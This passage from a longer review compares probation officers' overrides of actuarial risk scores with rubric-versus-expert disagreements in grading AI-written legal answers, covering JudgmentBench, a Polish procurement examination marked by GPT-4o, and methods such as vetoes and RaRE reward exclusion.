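Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, extended the research to 259,571 people and two years of arrests. The period they studied includes the earlier one, so this isn't an independent replication, but it separates the kinds of override. Federal policy let officers raise the level of anyone convicted of a sex offense, and also named other groups, such as people with severe mental illness. Officers had to justify any other override in writing. These are the results for the 10.6% of people whose level changed:

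| Type of override | People | AUC, original level | AUC, adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offense policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the loss in predictive accuracy came from the sex offense policy. Officers put 93% of this group at the highest level, so the levels barely distinguished one person from another. That is closer to a blanket rule than to an expert's view of an individual. The discretionary overrides test professional judgment more fairly, and they made prediction only moderately worse. Still, 21.7% of the people whom officers placed at high risk by discretion were arrested, compared with 29.3% of those in the same group whom the PCRA had scored as moderate.

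Cohen and colleagues reject the idea that supervision explains the 2020 results, because the overridden group's total arrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of levels. The identical totals don't support their conclusion, because both sets describe the same people. The matching rates in the 2016 table are better evidence.

### Results from other instruments

Canadian studies suggest the same thing. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) compared people convicted of sexual crimes with people convicted of other crimes. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) studied Ontario's version of the instrument. In *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018), most overrides lowered the risk level, which is unusual.

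| Study | People | Overridden | Share of overrides upward | Prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues | 26,150 | 35.1% for sexual crimes, 15.1% for others | About 90% | Worse |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% | Worse among those overridden |
| Orton and colleagues | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% | Generally worse |

*Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) reports the mildest result. Among about 11,000 young people in Ohio, the original risk levels predicted reoffending better than the levels after officers' adjustments, but officers had overridden only 7% of cases and the difference was not statistically significant.

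Some of these researchers had a financial or professional interest in the instruments. Wormith, who worked on two of the Canadian studies, received royalties from the LS/CMI, and several of the federal researchers worked for the office that runs the PCRA. But the direction of the results is consistent, and no study in this group found that overrides improved prediction.

### Rare decisive facts

The usual defense of overrides is that a professional may know something decisive that the instrument doesn't cover. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the broken leg should ignore the formula. Orton and colleagues give a similar example for probation, a person with a high score who is physically incapacitated.

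Overrides for this kind of reason should be rare, should sometimes lower the risk level, and should rest on facts that the instrument doesn't score. Most federal overrides don't fit this description. Over half of the reasons officers gave for discretionary overrides concerned things the PCRA already measures, such as substance abuse (the most common reason, at 25%) and criminal history. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting. The arrest data don't support giving a severe addiction more weight than the score already does.

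Overrides of young people's scores show a similar pattern. *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (Schmidt, Killen and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a sample of 1,259, officers were more likely to override scores near the top of the moderate range. Those officers may have been correcting for the sharp cut-off between levels more than responding to something unusual about the case.

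Professionals override some scores for reasons other than the person's risk of reoffending. Federal officers sometimes cited electronic monitoring, which adds work to a case but doesn't necessarily mean the person is more dangerous. Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, studied 15,744 offenders in Quebec and concluded that overrides arise when the predicted risk doesn't seem to match how the person should be managed. An officer may raise someone's risk level to get them closer attention. Arrest rates are then a poor test of whether the override was sensible, although the override still makes the risk level less reliable as a prediction.

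Some facts could still be decisive despite these results. Suppose 1,000 people have the same score and 200 of them will reoffend. Ten have made a credible threat, and eight of those ten will reoffend. If an officer overrides the score for only these ten, 80% of the overridden group reoffends. If the officer also overrides it for 90 others for ordinary reasons, the rate drops to about 25%, only slightly above the 20% for everyone. The excessive overrides almost completely hide the officer's accurate judgment about the ten.

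Developers of these instruments have suggested limiting overrides to 10% of cases, or even 2–3%. The federal rate was only slightly above the 10% limit, and a limit wouldn't ensure that officers override the right cases. Cohen and colleagues recommend using overrides sparingly but not banning them, partly because officers might otherwise change the item scores to get the risk level they want. That would make the system harder to audit, because an open override leaves a record of the disagreement.

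### Final judgments compared with summed scores

Structured professional judgment has a better record than overrides, but researchers have often tested it in a form that clinicians don't use. Orton and colleagues note that the main meta-analyses either added up the factor ratings or reduced the results to two risk groups. These meta-analyses mostly show that the listed factors are useful, not that the clinician's final verdict is.

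Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta analyses reveal about the comparison of structured* describes a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in accuracy between actuarial and structured-judgment instruments. Of the people the violence instruments classified as high risk, 41% later committed a violent offense, while 91% of those classified as low risk did not. Both kinds of instrument are evidently better at identifying people who are unlikely to be violent than those who will be.

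Studies of clinicians' final judgments give mixed results. A 2017 meta-analysis by Chevalier found that these judgments predict reoffending. Douglas, Ogloff and Hart (2003) studied 100 forensic psychiatric patients and found that the final HCR-20 judgment improved predictions of violence beyond the summed ratings. For sexual reoffending, however, a large 2009 meta-analysis by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found that structured judgment was less accurate than actuarial scores but more accurate than unstructured judgment. It is therefore unclear whether the final judgment usually predicts better than the summed ratings.

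These findings are consistent with the override studies. A clinician who uses the HCR-20 makes a judgment in every case, including the many in which it would agree with the sum of the item scores. Override studies cover only the cases in which the professional disagreed with the score. A professional could be fairly accurate overall and still be wrong in most of those cases.

### Collecting information and combining it

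Jack Sawyer argued in 1966 that the debate over experts and formulas confused two questions. One is how to collect the information, and the other is how to combine it. An expert or a formula can do either job:

| | A formula combines the information | An expert combines the information |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests and records supply it** | A program adds points for age and past convictions | A psychologist reads a set of test scores and gives a verdict |
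| **An expert supplies it** | An officer rates a person's attitudes, and a program adds up the ratings | A psychologist interviews the person and gives a verdict |

Sawyer reviewed 45 studies and found that formulas combined information better than experts did, regardless of how it was collected. The best results came from formulas that used both experts' observations and test data.

Sawyer also considered cases in which an expert sees the formula's prediction before giving a verdict, as happens in an override. The alternative is to add the expert's verdict to the formula as another input. A strong verdict can then shift the result, but only as far as its fixed weight allows.

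In Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients, at a time when the disease was nearly always fatal. They rated nine features of each biopsy and then the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression using the same pathologists' ratings of the separate features did predict survival. The pathologists had seen relevant things in the tissue but had not combined them in a way that reflected survival. The comparison somewhat favors the regression, though, because a severity rating isn't quite a forecast of survival.

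Later meta-analyses also found that formulas generally predict better than experts, though often only slightly. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63, the expert in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 65. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) estimated that formulas were 13% more accurate. The advantage was larger in hiring, where Kuncel and colleagues (2013) compared ways of combining the same information about applicants. Scores from formulas had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for experts' overall judgments.

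The older evidence on reoffending is weaker than these figures suggest. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, a review of earlier reviews, found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological problems. Many used court or administrative decisions as a stand-in for professional judgment. Viljoen and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, therefore included only studies that directly compared the tools with unstructured judgment. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments, the tools' total scores were still significantly more accurate.

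### Giving the overall rating last

Daniel Kahneman found a use for intuition when he redesigned the Israeli army's recruitment interviews in the 1950s. Until then, interviewers had talked to each recruit and formed a general impression, which predicted later performance poorly. Kahneman, who describes the work in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), had them ask factual questions about six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. To limit halo effects, they scored each trait from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next.

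The interviewers disliked being told not to use their intuition, so Kahneman added a last step. After scoring all six traits, they were to close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score from 1 to 5. The sum of the six trait scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, the final intuitive score did just as well. The army then gave the two scores equal weight.

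This is the best argument here for combining the two kinds of judgment, but it does not support overrides. The interviewer used intuition only after a disciplined look at the evidence, and that intuition had a fixed weight in the result. The order of the steps may not always matter, since the surgeons in Regehr and colleagues' study gave no better ratings after filling in a checklist.

### When no outcome settles the question

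All of this research depends on an outcome that neither the expert nor the instrument controls. Arrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending because the police never learn of many crimes, but it is good enough to show that officers who raised someone's risk level were usually wrong to expect more arrests. Much expert work has no comparable outcome to test judgments against, since a client may win a case despite a badly drafted brief, and a sick child may recover after bad advice.

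The score also deserves less deference when nobody has checked it against outcomes. Researchers tested the PCRA against later arrests, whereas the weights in the sick child example are one team's opinion. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even formulas with equal weights often predict better than experts, so rough weights may not be the main problem. But his formulas used factors known to matter and counted each in the right direction. A rubric doesn't meet those conditions if it doesn't cover invented drug doses or if it gives credit for advice that could delay a trip to the hospital.

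The standard that counts against probation officers would also count against the physician who prefers answer B, because the rubric already scores the physician's reason, the missing referral to emergency care. Arrest records showed that the officers were wrong to put extra emphasis on factors already in the score. No such record exists for the two answers, so an auditor can't tell from the stated reason alone whether the physician is counting a criterion twice or correcting a sum that handles it badly.

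## Legal work: which verdict should stand when rubric and expert disagree

Legal drafting has no measurable outcome, so Yang and colleagues designed the answers in JudgmentBench, released in May 2026, to follow an intended ranking.

### Attorneys' preferences and rubric scores

The benchmark has 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. One task is to revise an indemnification clause in a client's favor, and another is to prepare questions for a first client interview. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task that gave points for substance, structure and style and deducted them for faults such as invented material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers from prompts that asked for different degrees of six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness.

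The judges were 51 practicing attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. On each task, an attorney either scored three answers with the rubric or compared three answers in pairs, but not both.

| Measure | Pairwise preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that favor the intended answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
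| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The advantage of preferences looks enormous on one measure and modest on the other. The rank correlation pools all the attorneys' judgments on a task before checking the order, and pooling greatly magnifies a modest individual advantage. Each pair of levels on a task received about 17 preferences. If every attorney independently picks the intended answer with probability $p$, the chance that the majority is right is

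$$P = \sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{17-k}$$

This gives about 93% for $p = 0.669$, but only 64% for $p = 0.542$. The real results were similar. Pooled preferences put two levels in the intended order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on which levels were compared, while average rubric scores did so on 53% to 60%. The rank correlation also moves in large steps because there are only three levels, so swapping two neighboring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

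The pooled figure matters to a developer who can afford many judges per task. The single comparison is more relevant to an override, because one person usually decides whether to override. Having more attorneys apply the rubric wouldn't necessarily improve its results, since their average scores would converge on the rubric's own ranking.

Individual criteria rarely separated the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on one criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. The criteria seemed generally relevant, since 67 of the 84 items in five sampled rubrics concerned one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. Perhaps answers often tied because one that merely mentioned a point earned the same credit as one that analyzed it carefully.

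The study's main limitation is that prompts set the quality levels. An attorney with over 30 years' experience found the variation realistic, but all six qualities rose and fell together, which seldom happens in real drafts. The intended winner was also the longer answer in 99.3% of comparisons. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones and had attorneys who had judged the original pairs judge the new pairs. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

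To estimate the role of length, they assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Here $L$ is the part of the advantage associated with length and $Q$ is the rest. Solving gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so about 66% of the attorneys' preference for excellent answers was associated with length. The estimate is rough, and a longer legal answer may deserve to win because it covers more exceptions. But without the length difference, the attorneys would have chosen the excellent answer only about 57% of the time, not far above the rubric's 54.2% for all pairs.

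More experienced attorneys weren't clearly better at choosing the intended answer. The seven with at least 20 years in practice chose it 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the three with three years or less. With groups this small, the difference may be due to chance. It could also mean that senior lawyers value something other than what the prompts produced.

### The Polish procurement examination

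Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it must write a judgment on a set of facts in two hours. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three language models take the 2025 examination under the same time limit. The official committee marked the three judgments. GPT-4o then marked them too, using criteria from the committee's own documents and a correct legal analysis of the case. Each cell gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second:

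| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic of the ruling (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| **Total (100)** | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

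A candidate needs 50 points and no "cardinal errors" to pass, and all three models failed on both counts. The committee found that Claude cited articles that don't exist, that GPT-4.1 analyzed a legal problem the facts didn't raise, and that Bielik, a Polish model, dated its judgment before the appeal. GPT-4o largely missed such faults, and its scores for the three models spanned only 5 points, compared with 29 for the committee's.

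The polished language probably contributed to the error, since the texts at first seemed legally sound even to the committee. The case shows that a judge model can have the right criteria and the right solution and still be wrong by more than 50 points. Three answers to one case are too few to show how often this happens, and newer models may do better than GPT-4o.

### Rubrics and consistent grading

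Other research on law examinations is much more favorable to rubrics. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 language models on German student answers. It measured agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large gaps most. With a sample solution and a rubric, the best results were 0.91 in public law and 0.60 in criminal law. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that agreement was 0.58 and 0.31 with neither. The public law result comes from only 16 answers, and GPT-5.1 agreed less with the graders when it received the sample solution and rubric.

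Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Machines*, found a similar benefit on examinations from four US law-school courses. The model's marks correlated with the professor's at up to 0.93 when the model had a detailed rubric, and at most 0.80 without one. Rubrics also bring human graders closer together. In one German mock examination that Nagl describes, the spread between graders was 5.25 points out of 18 without a marking scheme and 2.94 with one.

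Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested which part of a rubric makes model grading reliable. Six judge model configurations graded answers to Taiwanese school examinations. When Lin removed the criteria but kept the official answer, their reliability was 0.888, about the same as with the full rubric. It fell to 0.628 when Lin removed the official answer too. However, no people graded these answers, and Lin warns that judges can agree and all be wrong.

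The Polish judge model had the official criteria and the correct analysis, and its marks were very consistent, but consistent marks can still be wrong. Nagl similarly notes that correlation can be perfect even if every grade is three points too high. These studies give good reason to provide a judge model with a rubric, but they don't show who is right when an expert objects to a particular score.

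### Fixed weights and vetoes

Fixed weights are the simplest arbitration rule. The final mark is always the same mixture of the two verdicts, so nobody has to decide individual disputes. With equal weights, the Polish judgments would have scored 62.5, 60 and 46.5, and two of the three would have reached the pass mark. To keep GPT-4.1's judgment below 50, the weight $w$ on the judge model's mark must satisfy

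$$88w + 37(1-w) < 50, \qquad \text{so} \quad w < \tfrac{13}{51} \approx 0.25$$

The formula for weighting two scores assumes that neither is too high or too low on average, but GPT-4o's marks were 51 to 77 points above the committee's. Fixed weights suit JudgmentBench better, because its rubric scores contained a little information about the intended order. However, any weight on the attorneys' preferences would also reward length.

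Nagl discusses a more limited mixture for exams, in which the examiner can award up to a tenth of the points for overall quality and must give a written reason. This would keep one person's impression from dominating the grade, but it couldn't correct an error as large as the Polish one, because taking ten points off 88 still leaves a pass.

A veto, like the one in OpenRS, is more drastic. *CARE* (2026), a training method, multiplies the ordinary rubric score $r$ by the verdicts on a set of hard constraints:

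$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_j s_j$$

Each $s_j$ is 1 if the answer respects constraint $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, so a single violation reduces the reward to zero. Yu and colleagues use a slightly more lenient rule, under which an answer can still earn a reward if it only partly meets one essential criterion, but not if it only partly meets two. The failure clauses in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* apply the same idea within a group of criteria.

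The Polish examination had a veto, the rule on cardinal errors, but the eight criteria that GPT-4o received did not include it. Adding it might not have helped, because GPT-4o missed the kind of error that should trigger the veto when it gave 28 out of 30 points for legal provisions to a text that cited non-existent articles. Software could have looked up the article numbers and compared the dates, which would have exposed faults in Claude's and Bielik's judgments. These checks would have been less useful for GPT-4.1's judgment, which took its provisions from the case description and went wrong in the analysis.

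In JudgmentBench, a badly applied veto could have made the ranking worse. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the answers, and it deducted an average of 1.9 points from intermediate answers but 3.0 from excellent ones. Without these deductions, it ranked excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. If each fault had disqualified an answer, the excellent answers would probably have been disqualified most often. These answers were longer and may really have contained more faults, or GPT-5.4 may just have marked more things as faults.

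### Overrides and third opinions

If an expert can override the rubric, the Polish result is right almost by definition, because the committee sets the standard. The committee's verdict is convincing mainly because it gave reasons that another lawyer can check against the statute, whereas the JudgmentBench attorneys gave none. Two attorneys who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed only 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers. When probation officers overrode risk scores, they generally made predictions worse.

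An expert's verdict should therefore stand when the expert names an error that others can confirm. A bare preference for the other answer is a good reason to look again, but not to change a score. German examination law takes a similar approach, as Nagl explains. Examiners may depart from a point scheme, but they must give the candidate the essential reasons for the grade and reconsider it if the candidate raises a substantiated objection.

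Nagl also proposes recording the judge model's original mark and every change an examiner makes, and classifying each change as a correction to how a criterion was applied, a change to the rubric or a decision about one case. If many changes concern the same criterion, the rubric probably needs revising.

Experts should reach their own verdict before they see the score, because second graders tend to move toward a grade they have already seen. Daniel Schwarcz, a co-author of *Grading Machines*, told the ABA Journal that he refuses to let AI grade first, though his reason is that his students expect a human to grade their work.

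When two human graders disagree, a third person usually decides, and the new US bar examination does this for written answers. JudgmentBench suggests that one extra person helps only moderately. If each attorney is right 66.9% of the time, a majority of three independent attorneys is right about 74% of the time. Larger panels do better, but they also reinforce any bias their members share, such as a preference for longer answers.

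A language model is a risky choice for the third opinion. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) looked at essay answers from the Thai bar examination, including cases that the grading regulation did not cover and on which three examiners split. According to Nagl, 22 of 26 judge models matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible. Polling more models would have made the majority look much stronger than it was. In the Polish case, a third model with GPT-4o's weaknesses would have outvoted the committee.

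### Revising a criterion or excluding the answer

Of these rules, only revising the criterion at fault can prevent the same dispute from recurring. It also creates work, because fairness requires regrading every answer that the old version affected. *APTER* (2026) automates part of the review by having a language model check a rubric for criteria that overlap or mix several points, then sort the criteria into those to keep, modify or delete.

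The Polish criterion on legal provisions is a good candidate for splitting, because a single 30-point item covers whether the cited laws exist, whether they are necessary and whether they apply. With separate items, an auditor could see which of these GPT-4o had given points for, though GPT-4o might still have given points for all three wrongly. In JudgmentBench, the first step would be to rewrite criteria on which answers nearly always tie. For a task about when a warrant expires, "states the expiration date" could become "explains what the holder loses if the date passes". Researchers can test such changes on the published answers, but a rubric adjusted until it matches the attorneys' choices may reward length.

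A developer who is training a model can also leave the disputed answer out, which an examination board can't do. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this in October 2026 with a system called RaRE, which is unrelated to the RARE method for video production. Two judge models read the whole rubric and rate each answer from 1 to $L$. The system measures their disagreement as

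$$d = \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{L - 1}$$

On a ten-point scale, ratings of 4 and 8 give $d = 4/9$, or 0.44. If $d$ is above a threshold, typically 0.30, RaRE replaces the answer's reward with the average for the rest of its group, so GRPO doesn't push the policy toward or away from that answer.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with several versions of the reward. The model trained with the best single judge scored 33.9% on HealthBench. Averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave only 30.7%, but excluding the roughly 5% of answers on which they disagreed most raised this to 34.7%. The best version, RaRE with confidence weights, also gives more weight to the more confident judge and reached 36.4%. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 41.2%, hardly more than the 40.6% with the best single judge. GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and was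 also one of the two judges used to train the best version, so the 36.4% may be somewhat too high.

RaRE responds to disagreement between two judge models that read the same rubric. No expert took part, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer excludes answers on which the rubric and an expert disagree. Its formula gives disagreements of 0.51 to 0.77 for the Polish marks, so the system would have discarded all three judgments. A policy would then have learned nothing from answers that deserved a very low reward. But two equally lenient models would have agreed, and the high marks would have stood.

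Excluding the cases where rubric and expert disagree would remove at least a third of the data in JudgmentBench. There are 90 combinations of a task and two quality levels, and in at least 31 of them either the pooled preferences or the average rubric scores gave the intended order, but not both. These disputed cases are probably the most informative about the rubrics.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

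The right rule depends on why the verdicts differ. It makes sense to check first whether the judge misapplied a criterion, because the answer's text can usually settle that. The judge should quote the passage that earned the credit, and someone who doesn't know the total score should mark that criterion again. Nagl distinguishes between whether the passage exists (the only question software can check), whether it means what the judge thinks, and whether it deserves the points.

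*MetaRubric* describes a common error of this kind, "vacuous credit", in which a judge accepts a generic statement in place of the specific information or action a criterion requires. Another useful test is to delete the decisive passage, which should lower the criterion's mark. In the Polish case, comparing the cited articles with the statute would be enough to show that GPT-4o had misapplied the criterion on legal provisions.

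If the marks are right, the rubric may be missing a criterion. Comparing the expert's written reason with the rubric line by line can show whether it is. If no criterion covers the reason, someone can draft one and apply it to answers outside the dispute. If independent experts tend to prefer the answers that meet it, the criterion belongs in the rubric. *PRBench* (2025), a collection of rubrics for legal and financial questions, has an independent expert agree or disagree with each criterion. That should catch bad criteria, but a reviewer can easily overlook a missing one. The Polish case also had this fault, because GPT-4o's instructions did not include the rule on cardinal errors.

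Sometimes the rubric covers the expert's reason and the judge marks it correctly, but the wrong answer still gets the higher total. The problem may then be the weights, or the decision to add them up, as when answer A won in the sick child example. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) shows that overlapping criteria can have the same effect by rewarding one recommendation three times.

A panel of experts can test the weights by rating how necessary each criterion is without seeing the disputed answers. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared expert-written weights with the ratings of a five-member panel. The average correlation was only 0.195, and 10 of 48 rubrics tended to give more weight to the less necessary criteria. Wrong weights can't explain the Polish result, though. GPT-4o gave every judgment at least half marks on every criterion, so every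 judgment would have scored at least 50 points under any set of weights.

The same test can help with the physician who prefers answer B for the sick child. A panel of physicians could judge whether any amount of home advice makes up for the missing referral. If not, the physician was correcting the summed score, and the referral should be a veto criterion. If so, the physician may have counted the referral twice.

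The remaining possibility is that the expert made a mistake. To check this, other experts can judge the same answers without seeing the score or the first verdict, and the first expert can judge them again some weeks later. Another test is to change a feature that shouldn't matter, as JudgmentBench did with length, and see whether the verdict changes. When Cope and colleagues reviewed the largest gaps between the professors' marks and the model's, they found that both had made errors.

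Even the Polish committee may have made a mistake. Karp and colleagues report that it faulted Claude for naming a one-member panel instead of a three-member one, and GPT-4.1 for naming several members when the case required one. Both models wrote about the same case, so one of these objections seems to be wrong, unless the researchers misreported them. Correcting the error wouldn't turn either model's judgment into a pass, but the contradiction shows that experts' reasons need checking too.

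In some disagreements, neither side is mistaken. Eric Posner, another of the *Grading Machines* researchers, says in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that every examination probably has a range of reasonable grades. On the Thai essays, the examiners' agreement was 0.75 where the regulation was explicit but only 0.36 overall. German law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. In such cases, more evidence about the answer won't settle the disagreement. Whoever is responsible for the rubric has to choose one reading and apply it to everyone, or give credit for both.
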